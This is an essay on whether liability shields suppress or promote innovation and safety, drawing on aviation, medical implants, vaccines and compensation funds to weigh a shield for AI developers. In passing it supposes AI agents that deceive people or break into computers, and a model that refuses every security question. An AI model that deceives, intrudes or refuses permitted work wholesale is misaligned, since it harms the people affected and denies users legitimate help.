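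The economy was also booming, and a new arrangement called fractional ownership let companies buy shares in a business jet. Fractional ownership mainly helped jet sales, so it cannot explain much of the increase in piston aircraft shipments, which nearly quadrupled between 1994 and 2000. The six experts GAO consulted rated the 1994 Act as the most important cause of the manufacturing recovery, though one of them came from the manufacturers' association.

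Even so, manufacturers shipped less than a sixth as many aircraft in 2000 as in 1978, and shipments fell again in 2001 and 2002 with the Act still in force. Prices did not fall under the Act either. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were building more advanced models. Liability probably explains why established companies nearly abandoned small piston aircraft and why Cessna returned to them. But most of the lost sales never came back, which suggests that the other causes also reduced sales.

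### When liability increases research

Lawsuits can also encourage innovation if companies respond by designing safer products. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this in 1993 with data on large American companies in the 1980s. They found that companies that spent more on liability insurance also tended to spend a larger share of their revenue on research, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019).

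This correlation does not prove that liability caused the research, because companies that do a lot of research may sell newer and riskier products and so pay more for insurance. A study of large companies can also miss small ones that closed and products that nobody launched. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found better evidence of causation by comparing American states. Patenting of medical devices fell significantly where legislatures reduced doctors' malpractice liability, apparently because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less use for devices that prevent injuries.

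Their study of medical implants found the opposite effect, and it is the most useful precedent for AI because the lawsuits targeted a supplier of general-purpose material. In the 1980s, Vitek led the American market for jaw implants. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. More than 1,600 people, including patients' spouses, brought 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it over $40 million.

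DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after patients with silicone breast implants began to sue silicone suppliers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. This affected makers of heart valves and pacemakers, whose products had nothing to do with the original injuries.

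Galasso and Luo measured the damage using American medical-device patents from applications filed between 1985 and 1995. They compared kinds of technology in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants with other medical devices, excluding jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which patenting in the implant group fell by 36% relative to the others. Patenting by American companies also fell relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. That difference is hard to explain by patients becoming wary of implants, which should have hurt foreign companies too.

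Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protected suppliers from implant lawsuits as long as they did not design or make the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four or five years later. Galasso and Luo treat this as illustrative because they did not set out to measure the Act's effect. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any injuries those devices might have caused.

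### Why a supplier leaves one market

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a small model. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to many other industries. After their own development costs, implant makers value a unit at anything from 0 to 1, spread evenly, so at a price *p* a share 1 − *p* of them buy. The material costs nothing to produce, but each unit that goes into an implant brings an expected legal cost *l*. The supplier's profit from implants is

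*(p − l)(1 − p)*

which is highest when *p = (1 + l)/2*. The share of implant makers that buy is then *(1 − l)/2*. With no legal risk, half of them buy. If *l* is 0.5, a quarter do. Once *l* reaches 1, it equals the most that any implant maker would pay, so the supplier does better to leave that market altogether. Its sales to other industries don't change, and neither does its reason to improve the material. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in polymer patenting, even at DuPont.

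A developer that sells access to a base model, a general-purpose model that other companies build products on, resembles DuPont in some ways. It serves many industries, it can't easily foresee every use, and many of its customers are small companies that would go bankrupt after a serious accident, as Vitek did. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Ball worries that an injured person would sue Anthropic over an agent that someone else built and deployed, which is the same problem DuPont faced.

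Polymer suppliers, however, earned only 0.005% as much from implants as from their other markets, so they lost almost nothing by leaving. A model developer usually charges by use, so a hospital that relies heavily on a model pays more than one that tries it occasionally, and the developer can add a charge for legal risk. It might also require customers to cover its legal costs, as some of the remaining polymer suppliers did. Small AI companies would struggle to make that promise credibly now that insurers are excluding AI from many policies.

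A model also contributes more to an accident than a polymer does. DuPont's customers chose how to shape and test its material, and DuPont could tell them to rely on their own medical judgment. When an AI agent deceives someone or breaks into a computer, the fault may lie in how the developer trained it, and the customer may be unable to find or fix that fault. Shielding the developer would then protect the company best able to prevent the harm.

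The 1998 Act suggests a narrower rule for AI. It could protect the developer of a sound model that another company put to a dangerous use, but not a developer whose model was defective or who helped design the other company's product. Courts would still have to decide which had happened, which is often harder with an AI model than with a piece of plastic.

Open-weight developers are closer to DuPont financially, because they may earn nothing from a particular use. But DuPont could refuse to sell to implant makers and still supply everyone else, whereas a developer cannot refuse anyone once it has published its weights. If one use seems too risky, the developer's surest protection is not to publish them.

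### Looking for suppression in AI

The largest AI companies rapidly increased their spending on data centres in 2025 and 2026, even as authors, consumers and users' families sued them. This is good evidence that lawsuits have not yet stopped frontier development as a whole. AI companies also have much more revenue to cover legal claims than the DTP makers had. Four leading vendors earned about $14.2 billion from consumers in 2025, so plaintiffs would have to claim more than $284 billion from them to match the 20-to-1 ratio of 1984.

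Lawsuits could have suppressed some uses of AI even though investment is rising. Implant patenting fell by more than a third while DuPont's work on polymers continued as before, so looking only at DuPont would not have revealed the decline. Similarly, a developer could stop offering medical advice without cancelling any data centres, because the same data centres can serve programmers. Investors may also be spending freely because they expect the courts to be lenient, in which case the boom is weak evidence of how developers would respond to strict liability.

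Spending by large companies is even weaker evidence about small ones. Anthropic could afford its copyright settlement, but the cost of defending a single case might put a startup out of business. Spending is also weak evidence about open release. A developer might stop publishing weights because it fears lawsuits, wants to charge for access, or wants to keep control of a dangerous model, and its spending could rise in every case.

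*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) combined records of lawsuits and new products at leading medical-device companies. After lawsuits, both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer products of the kind that had led to the suits. The study found no such decline in other kinds of device and no slowdown in patenting, so counting only patents would have missed the decline in new products.

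The same design would work for AI. If lawsuits over a particular kind of chatbot discourage companies from offering it, launches should fall afterwards relative to other AI products and to similar chatbots in countries where such suits are rare. Manning's method would also work if a developer charged more for the same model when a customer used it in medicine. Changes in contracts would be more direct evidence, especially if several developers banned the same use soon after one of them was sued. For small companies, the evidence would be a fall in new startups in the uses that had attracted lawsuits, without a similar fall elsewhere.

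Open release is harder to study because so few companies decide whether to publish a frontier model's weights. Researchers could compare developers that have assets in the United States with foreign developers that American courts can't easily reach. If only the first group stopped publishing weights after a new liability law took effect, fear of lawsuits would be a likely reason, though the two groups also differ in their business plans and in how their governments treat open models.

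Even clear evidence that lawsuits drive products off the market would not settle whether AI developers need a shield, because the withdrawal of some products, such as a dangerous chatbot, could be a good outcome. The withdrawal of DTP vaccines was alarming because medical authorities overwhelmingly agreed that vaccination did far more good than harm, and because much of the harm from losing the vaccines would fall on unvaccinated infants. A developer asking for similar protection should be able to name the product that lawsuits would remove and the people who would be worse off without it.

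## Whether limits on liability made products less safe

A liability shield can keep a useful product on sale and still make it more dangerous, because its maker no longer pays for all the injuries it causes. But the best study of the 1994 aircraft law, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), estimated that a light aircraft's chance of an accident fell by about 11% once its manufacturer was no longer liable. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall to owners and pilots, who took more care when they could no longer sue.

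### The 18-year comparison

An aircraft's manufacturer and its owner can both prevent accidents, but no liability rule that divides the loss gives both of them the full benefit of doing so. Let *L* be the loss from an accident and *s* the share the manufacturer must pay. If either of them takes a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by *r*, society saves *rL*, of which the manufacturer saves *rsL* and the owner saves *r(1 − s)L*.

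Suppose an accident would cost a product's owner $1 million, of which the manufacturer would have to pay $800,000. A $500 inspection that cuts the risk by one in a thousand is worth $1,000 to society but only $200 to the owner, who skips it. If the manufacturer owed nothing, the inspection would be worth the full $1,000 to the owner. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else bears the cost.

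Most changes in liability affect manufacturers and customers at once, which makes moral hazard hard to measure. The 1994 Act ends a manufacturer's liability for an aircraft 18 years after delivery, when it is far too late to change the design. Two aircraft of the same model may differ in age by only a few years, yet only the newer one's owner can sue the manufacturer. If accidents become less common just after aircraft turn 18, the most likely reason is that their owners take more care.

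Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft from American registration records for 1982 to 2003 and matched them with federal accident reports. Half the sample had been in an accident, compared with 13% of the fleet, so they weighted the results to correct for this. They also controlled for each aircraft's model, year of manufacture and approved uses, and for the gradual effects of ageing.

| Comparison | Change in the yearly chance of an accident | Statistically significant? |
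|---|---|---|
| Aircraft over 18 against younger ones, before and after the Act | 11.23% lower | Yes |
| Aircraft turning 18 after the Act | 11.55% lower | Yes |
| Aircraft aged 19 against those aged 17, before and after the Act | 15.81% lower | No |
| The first comparison, with an imaginary law in 1987 | Slightly higher | No |

The imaginary law is a useful check because, if aircraft became safer at 18 years old for some reason unrelated to the Act, the same drop should have appeared before 1994. The size of the effect is less certain. The first estimate rises to 19% assuming risk changes linearly with age, while more flexible assumptions give 10% to 12%. The published version of the study put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

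The working paper probably overstates how much the Act contributed to the decline in accidents. Accidents fell by about 22% between 1994 and 2002, and Helland and Tabarrok attribute half of this to the Act. But the 11% reduction they estimate applies only to exempt aircraft, which made up about 65% of the fleet when the Act passed and 85% a decade later, so the Act explains roughly a third to two-fifths of the decline. Accidents were also falling before the Act, from 3,083 in 1982 to 1,778 in 1993.

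### What owners and pilots did differently

After the Act, owners seem to have retired old aircraft sooner. The share of a model's aircraft in active use fell by about 5% when the aircraft lost their cover. Night flying, which had averaged 13% of hours, fell by about two-thirds, which matters because 28% of night accidents were fatal, compared with 15% of daytime ones. Total hours may also have fallen, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. The survey behind these estimates of aircraft use covered only two years after the Act.

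Precautions such as seat belts were harder to study because only accident reports recorded them, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that federal investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. In these accidents, the Act was associated with increases of about 5 percentage points in seat-belt use, 13 in flight plans and 14 in recent inspections. There was no clear change in whether pilots had completed their biennial flight reviews or whether emergency transmitters worked. These comparisons did not account for differences between aircraft models, so they are weaker evidence than the accident estimates.

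Part of the safety gain came from people flying less rather than from each flight becoming safer. Flying less was still a benefit if the flights weren't worth their full risk.

It is also unclear how many lives the change saved. In the working paper, the whole decline came from minor accidents, which made up only 12% of the total. The estimates implied that minor accidents had almost disappeared, which Helland and Tabarrok found hard to believe. Yet they assumed that deaths fell in proportion to all accidents, and on that basis calculated that the Act would prevent about 58 deaths a year. According to Marginal Revolution, the published study did find fewer major accidents when no mechanical failure was involved.

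### Old aircraft and new designs

Helland and Tabarrok compare aircraft designed long before 1994, so their study can't show whether manufacturers designed new aircraft less carefully afterward. Any such effect was probably modest. Manufacturers remained liable for an aircraft's first 18 years and could still reduce the risk of successful claims by addressing patterns of accidents in particular models, as the magazine Flying notes.

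An AI shield that began when a developer released a model would remove that incentive from the start. A shield that began later could still affect the safety of a hosted model, because the developer can keep changing it. Only open-weight models, which developers can't recall, would be like old aircraft, whose original design is already fixed when the shield begins.

Limits on liability might also improve safety by making newer products affordable. Nelson and Drews estimated in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (2008) that the ageing of the light aircraft fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. They blamed liability costs for making new aircraft expensive and encouraging people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability can explain only part of that increase, because recessions, fuel prices and cheap used aircraft also reduced sales of new aircraft.

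AI developers could make a similar argument if liability delayed safer models and left customers using older ones or building their own systems from open weights. The developers would have to show that the new models were safer overall, since a new model may make fewer mistakes but also be better at hacking.

Wider studies of limits on lawsuits give conflicting results. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) linked the limits that American states adopted between 1980 and 2000 to about 7,500 additional deaths. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) linked much the same limits to 24,000 fewer deaths from accidents other than road accidents. The 2007 paper suggested that lower liability costs had made medicines and safety equipment cheaper.

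The results might be opposite because drivers often injure strangers, but the two kinds of accident differ in many other ways. One reform, a higher standard of proof for punitive damages, was associated with more deaths on the roads and fewer elsewhere. Limits on product liability were associated with fewer deaths in both studies. The estimate for non-road accidents also changed greatly as the work developed. It was 14,222 in a 2005 draft, which Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005) dismissed as junk science. The two totals are too uncertain to predict what an AI liability shield would do.

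### How lawsuits affect design

Medical devices offer better evidence about design. Galasso and Luo found that defendants became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the kind at issue while a lawsuit was under way. The lawsuits lasted seven years on average.

The devices that companies did introduce appear to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems later reported, and the share fell further for devices introduced after the lawsuits ended. During litigation, companies also shifted their patents towards safety. The main weakness is that Galasso and Luo didn't know how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate an injury rate. Doctors might also have avoided using a controversial kind of device on their sickest patients.

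Lawsuits can delay safety improvements as well as encourage them. A company that redesigns a product may give plaintiffs evidence that the old design was defective, so lawyers advise caution about redesigns during litigation. An AI developer facing a lawsuit over its chatbot might hesitate to fix it for the same reason. States differ on whether a jury may hear evidence of a redesign, and a clear rule excluding it would give companies less reason to delay fixes.

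In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court shielded manufacturers from most state lawsuits over the design of devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that device approvals then rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones. Manufacturers had apparently been holding back some risky devices for fear of lawsuits. Patients weren't necessarily worse off, since a risky device may still be a patient's best chance of survival. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with liability having shifted from manufacturers to doctors.

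For two decades the FDA let makers of some devices report problems to a database that the public couldn't see. Galasso and Luo also found that problems in the FDA's public database made lawsuits more likely, but additional problems in the hidden one did not. An AI law that kept incident reports confidential might likewise help a regulator while leaving victims without the evidence they need to sue. However, publishing the reports may make companies less willing to file them.

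### What replaced lawsuits for vaccines

After the 1986 Act, federal agencies took over much of the work of keeping vaccines safe. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) describes the system. A vaccine's licence specifies how the company must make it and what warnings must accompany it, and the company ordinarily needs the FDA's approval to change either. More than 90 regulations govern production, including the plumbing and ventilation of each factory. The FDA can also require samples and test results from a batch before the company sells it.

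Most of this regulation predates the 1986 Act, which added the duty to report side effects and the national programme that promotes safer designs. Government scientists also work with eight managed-care organisations to look for vaccine safety problems in large groups of patients, without relying on individual doctors to report them.

In 1999, doctors' reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants quickly led health officials to suspend use of the first rotavirus vaccine, less than a year after the FDA had licensed it. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Fear of lawsuits may have influenced the company, since it could still have been sued over its warnings, but officials had already stopped routine use.

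Whether manufacturers replace a mediocre design is a harder test of limits on liability than whether they withdraw a dangerous one. In the 1980s, families argued that manufacturers should have sold a safer whooping-cough vaccine. Bexis (2010), a lawyer who defended the manufacturers, objects that the FDA had not approved the supposed alternative. Ohio's highest court rejected the families' argument in 1988. During the 1990s, the United States switched to an acellular vaccine, which contains purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole killed cells and causes fewer reactions. Wyeth, which had bought the vaccine maker Lederle, stopped making the old vaccine in 1998.

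This shows that vaccine designs kept improving after the Act, but it is weak evidence of whether they would improve without any threat of design lawsuits. Japan had been using acellular vaccines since 1981, so the design was not new. Manufacturers also couldn't be sure that the Act protected their designs until the Supreme Court decided *Bruesewitz* in 2011. Georgia's highest court had allowed a design claim to proceed in 2008.

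### Approval and improvement

Justice Sotomayor thought the majority had left manufacturers with "only carrots and no sticks", because federal oversight had a gap that lawsuits had filled. The FDA checks whether each vaccine submitted to it is safe and effective, but not whether the manufacturer could have designed a better one, and it can't revoke a licence merely because the science has advanced. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compares vaccines already on the market, but can't order a manufacturer to change one. Competition doesn't fill the gap either, because most childhood vaccines have only one or two makers.

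The majority replied that the safest design isn't always the best, because making a vaccine slightly safer may make it less effective. Experts can weigh the benefit to millions of people more easily than a jury that sees one badly injured child. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the paediatricians' professional body, also told the Court that progress in vaccine development could halt if design lawsuits returned.

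Both arguments apply to AI. A model that refuses every question about computer security is less useful both to thieves and to the people defending against them, and a jury might consider only the theft. But approval gives a developer no reason to do more than the regulator requires. In the invented case from the first section, a $40 million safeguard cuts the chance of a billion-dollar loss to 4%. Suppose a licence requires this safeguard, and another measure costing $5 million would cut the chance to 3%. The second measure would prevent $10 million of expected harm, but a licensed developer that nobody could sue would save nothing by adopting it.

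A regulator can raise its standards when it learns about a better safeguard. Lawsuits are most useful when the developer learns about it first.

### Oversight of frontier AI in December 2026

Vaccines and light aircraft must be approved before release, but no federal statute requires this of frontier models. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026 that the Trump administration nevertheless operates something close to an approval system. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

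These measures could develop into a system like the FDA's, but a later administration could drop an approval practice that isn't written into law. Congress has three main bills before it:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive about what developers must do.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

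All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The three bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. This is a change from July, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin presented an earlier FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That version's requirements included independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, and varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

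States have concentrated on disclosure. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, and the Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, the audit bill. A California developer may comply with the law by publishing and following a weak framework, whereas a vaccine manufacturer must persuade the FDA that its product is safe.

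| Safeguard | Vaccines after the 1986 Act | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A federal licence | Administration practice, with no statute requiring it |
| Changes to the product | Federal approval for changes to production or warnings | No statutory approval |
| Reports of harm | Manufacturers and health workers must report side effects | Developers must report some incidents under state law |
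| Stopping a dangerous product | The FDA can revoke the licence | Pending bills would let the government block models |

Campaign groups want Congress to pass binding federal rules rather than settle for disclosure. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations complained that the public and lawmakers can't tell whether companies keep their own safety promises. They asked for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. The groups favour strict regulation in general, but their complaint is especially relevant to a liability shield, because barring design lawsuits now would remove one outside check on developers before Congress had passed a law to replace it.

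### Users and third parties

Aircraft safety improved because the people who lost their right to sue could also prevent accidents. Pilots could stay on the ground at night, and owners could have their planes inspected. Some AI customers have similar control. A business can limit how much an agent can spend, and a programmer can test code before using it. If developers owed these customers less for losses from overspending or faulty code, the customers might take more of these precautions.

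Users would need to know about a danger before they could guard against it. Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying their aviation result to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and gives consumers a lot of safety information. Pilots also need licences and regular reviews. A child using a chatbot, or an adult who believes its medical advice during an emergency, is in a much weaker position than a pilot. Even a capable business may be unable to spot a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances.

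Third parties usually can't offset a developer's carelessness by taking more care themselves. If a release endangers a town, the residents can't change the model and may not know it exists. A shield would leave them with the risk without leading them to take more care.

Cyberattacks fall between the two. A company can back up its data and repair known weaknesses, so compensation might make it slightly less careful. But it can't choose which AI agent attacks it, and good defences won't stop every attack. A court could reduce the damages awarded to a company that ignored obvious precautions without excusing the developer whose agent broke in.

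The 1994 Act's exception for people who weren't aboard fits this distinction. An AI law could similarly limit only the claims of informed business customers. Limiting third parties' claims would need a different justification, because the evidence from old aircraft concerns the people who owned and flew them.

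## How well compensation funds pay victims

A law that stops people from suing can still compensate them if it sets up an effective fund. Three American funds have produced different results. The vaccine programme that Congress created in 1986 now approves most claims but takes years to decide them. The PREP Act's fund, which covers injuries from vaccines and other products used in health emergencies, has rejected nearly all the Covid-19 claims decided so far. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund paid almost every bereaved family within three years of the attacks.

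| Measure | Vaccine programme, to August 2026 | PREP Act fund, Covid-19 claims to June 2026 | September 11 fund, 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | About 30,100 | 14,152 | About 7,200 |
| Share approved | 50% of decisions since 1988, 84% since October 2025 | 1.5% of decisions | About 77% of claims filed |
| Time to a decision | 2 to 3 years on average | About 2 years for a full review | Last payments due within 6 months of the filing deadline |
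| Size of awards | $378,000 on average, but $138,000 in 2025 | Usually under $10,000 | $1.27 million on average |
| Source of money | A tax on doses, with $4.7 billion in reserve | Yearly votes of Congress | Taxpayers, without limit |

A fund should reject claims for injuries that its product did not cause, so a high approval rate isn't always a good sign, and the reasons for rejection matter more than the rate.

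### The vaccine programme's backlog

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the federal health department, runs the vaccine programme. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports 13,310 successful petitions and 13,360 dismissals since 1988, but the success rate has varied widely over time. In the early 2000s, thousands of families claimed that vaccines had caused autism. The special masters found no credible evidence for this and dismissed more than 4,300 petitions, mostly about autism, in 2011 and 2012. KFF, a health policy research group, calculates in *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) that 28% of decisions favoured claimants in the ten years to 2015 and 77% in the ten years after that.

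Congress designed the vaccine injury programme for children, but adults filed about 94% of petitions between June 2024 and November 2025, according to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025). Most petitions now concern the flu vaccine. Shoulder injuries, which were added to the Vaccine Injury Table in 2017, are easier to prove than brain injuries and usually milder. This helps explain why more claims succeed and why the average award fell from about $402,000 in 2015 to $138,000 in 2025.

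Claims outside the table remain much harder to win. The largest recent group of these claims, besides autism, involves the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). Since 2006, 25% of decided HPV petitions have been compensated, compared with 86% for flu. Part of the gap arises because HRSA counts withdrawals as dismissals, and some HPV claimants withdrew to sue the manufacturer, Merck. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one lawyer who filed and then withdrew about 320 cases. In one of them, the chief special master refused to pay the lawyer's fees because the petition was plainly a formality before a lawsuit.

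Even successful claimants often have to bargain over causation. Of the claims filed from 2006 to 2024, 11,050 succeeded. The health department conceded only 4,010 of these and settled 6,506 without accepting that the vaccine was to blame. Claimants won the other 534 in contested decisions. An AI fund with a similar table would probably settle many claims without accepting blame.

Congress wanted special masters to decide each petition within 240 days. A 2014 GAO audit, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half excluding autism claims. HRSA now puts the average at two to three years. In September 2025, more than 3,400 petitions were pending, or about 425 for each of the eight special masters. They decide roughly 1,300 a year, so the backlog amounts to more than two and a half years of work.

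The programme has plenty of money. Its trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, nearly 15 times what it spent that year, and earned more from interest than from the vaccine tax. But the statute still allows only eight special masters, even though the Congressional Research Service found that yearly filings had risen by 62% in a decade. The $250,000 limit for pain and suffering and the $250,000 death payment have not changed since 1986. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since then, so both are worth about a third of their original value. KFF notes that a bill to appoint more special masters and raise the payments with inflation has failed to advance.

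### How much of the money reaches victims

The vaccine programme has paid $5.67 billion to claimants and their lawyers since 1988, and 89% of it went to claimants. Their share fell from 91% in 2015 to 69% in 2025 as awards shrank. Lawyers' fees and costs came to about $44,000 per award in 2025. A shoulder injury brings a smaller award than a brain injury, but a lawyer must still collect medical records, consult experts and negotiate.

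These figures leave out the government's own lawyers, medical reviewers and special masters. KFF puts the trust fund's total expenses in 2025 at $314 million. HRSA reports $143 million for claimants, about 45% of that total. The fund also received $63 million in refunds that year. If all of the refunds were unspent money from the same budget, the claimants' share rises to 57%.

Lawsuits may pay victims at least as large a share of total spending. The malpractice article's mid-1980s figure for tort overhead, 120% of compensation, implies that victims get $100 of every $220 spent, also about 45%. The comparison is rough and makes the courts look better than they should, because many people with a sore shoulder would never find a lawyer willing to sue a drug company. Still, a no-fault fund can be expensive to run if it examines causation claim by claim.

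The vaccine programme has a clearer advantage in speed. Rizek (2025), speaking for HRSA in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, says the programme's claims are decided faster than other tort cases, but gives no figure for those other cases. The medical-device lawsuits that Galasso and Luo studied lasted seven years on average, compared with two to three years for a vaccine petition. Simpler tort cases, such as those over car accidents, may well finish sooner than either.

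### The health department's plans for the vaccine programme

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wants to overhaul the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. In July 2025 he called it "a morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" (Bloomberg Government, *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves*, 2025). KFF notes that he offered no evidence. That September, one of his advisers said a team was considering how to bring autism cases into the programme. In January 2026 the department dismissed half the members of the advisory commission that reviews changes to the Vaccine Injury Table.

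Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026) describes a petition from the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group, to expand an injury table that now has 47 entries. The group threatened to sue if Kennedy did not start the process within 60 days.

Adding autism to the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) could bankrupt its fund. In The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026), law professor Peter Grossi estimates that covering every case of profound autism would cost more than $30 billion a year, plus $100 billion to $250 billion for older cases. Paying for 5% of the older cases at the lower estimate, or 2% at the higher one, would cost $5 billion, more than the fund's whole reserve. No credible evidence links vaccines to autism, so these payments would use up money meant for vaccine injuries.

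Removing vaccines from the table would also hurt claimants, because both the right to compensation and the manufacturers' protection depend on it. People injured by a delisted vaccine would have to sue, which a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* warned could do them "a tremendous amount of damage". The concern arose because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had issued a new childhood vaccine schedule. A federal court suspended the schedule on 16 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*.

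The department's latest plan, from October 2026, aims to improve evidence about vaccine injuries. It includes a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, better monitoring and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better data could help special masters decide claims outside the table. Paying for reports will probably also bring in more reports of coincidental symptoms, which researchers would have to separate from real injuries.

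A legislature could protect an AI fund from popular but doubtful additions to its list of covered harms. It could require an independent estimate of each addition's cost and raise the levy to cover that cost before the addition took effect.

### The PREP Act fund's rejections

HRSA also runs the PREP Act's fund, officially the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, but its own staff decide the claims. By 1 June 2026 they had decided 7,407 of the 14,152 claims over Covid-19 products, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). They found 109 people eligible, and 60 had received money. They rejected the other 7,298 for these reasons:

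- 2,944 claimants had not supplied the medical records HRSA asked for;
- 2,633 had missed the filing deadline;
- 1,457 had not met the standard of proof or had no covered injury; and
- 264 had not named a covered product.

HRSA therefore made more than three-quarters of its rejections for missing records or lateness, without deciding whether the product caused the injury. Among claims that it decided on the medical evidence, about 7% succeeded. That is still very low, partly because the law demands "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury. Such evidence hardly exists for a new product, so injured people may go uncompensated because scientists don't yet know enough about its effects. Victims of a new kind of AI accident would have the same difficulty under that standard.

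Claimants to the US Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program must file within one year of receiving the product, even if the injury becomes apparent later. They must also pay their own lawyers. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, an audit from December 2024, found that a separate panel had upheld 389 of the 392 rejections it reviewed. Courts cannot review the result.

The fund was also unprepared for a large emergency. When the pandemic began, it had four staff and accepted claims only by post. By June 2024 it had paid about $419,000 to 14 people for Covid-19 injuries. At that time it employed about 30 people, whose salaries must have cost several times that amount each year. A complete review took 24 months on average. HRSA began work on a table of Covid-19 vaccine injuries in 2022, and in July 2026 HHS was still preparing to propose one, as Fierce Pharma's *In compensation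 push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports.

Sweden's drug-injury insurer did better. It already had contracts for extra medical reviewers, so Covid-19 claims did not lengthen its average decision time. Swedish claimants have ten years to file and can authorise the insurer to collect their medical records, which avoids the two most common reasons the American fund rejects claims.

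### The September 11 bargain

Congress created the September 11 fund within two weeks of the attacks, in the same law that rescued the airlines from possible ruin. The law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance. Victims could claim from the fund or sue, but anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue over the attacks, with narrow exceptions such as suits against the terrorists. Congress later extended the liability limit to airport security companies. The limit also applied if the government tried to recover its payments from a protected company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001*.

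Families were slow to file claims with the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. Government Executive's *Making amends* (2004) reports that Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, had received only 2,191 claims by August 2003. Thousands more arrived before the deadline that December. A one-year deadline like the PREP Act's could have shut out many of these people, though some would no doubt have filed sooner if they had to.

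The 9/11 fund compensated 97% of the families of those killed. *Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros et al., 2004) reports payments of $7.049 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries, an average of about $1.27 million across the two groups. CBS News' *Most 9/11 Families Opt For Fund* puts the number of injury claims at about 4,300, so the fund did not pay roughly 1,600 of them.

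Each award depended partly on the income the victim would have earned, so the family of a banker could receive far more than the family of a dishwasher who died in the same building. Many people find that hard to accept when the money comes from taxpayers, who might reasonably want to treat every death alike. The fund also subtracted life insurance and some other payments, so a family that had paid for insurance could receive less than a similar family that had not.

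The argument for replacing lost income is that courts do so too. If the September 11th fund had offered every family the same moderate sum, those who lost the most income would have had the strongest reason to sue. Congress wanted high participation because it kept claims away from the airlines. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* notes that the statute set no limit on any person's award or the total. Plaintiffs would also have had to share the airlines' limited insurance, which made lawsuits unattractive.

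The fund had advantages that most AI funds would lack. Everyone knew what had caused the deaths, and employers and airlines could help identify the victims. Taxpayers also bore the entire cost, which was easier to defend after a terrorist attack than it would be after an accident caused by a profitable developer's model.

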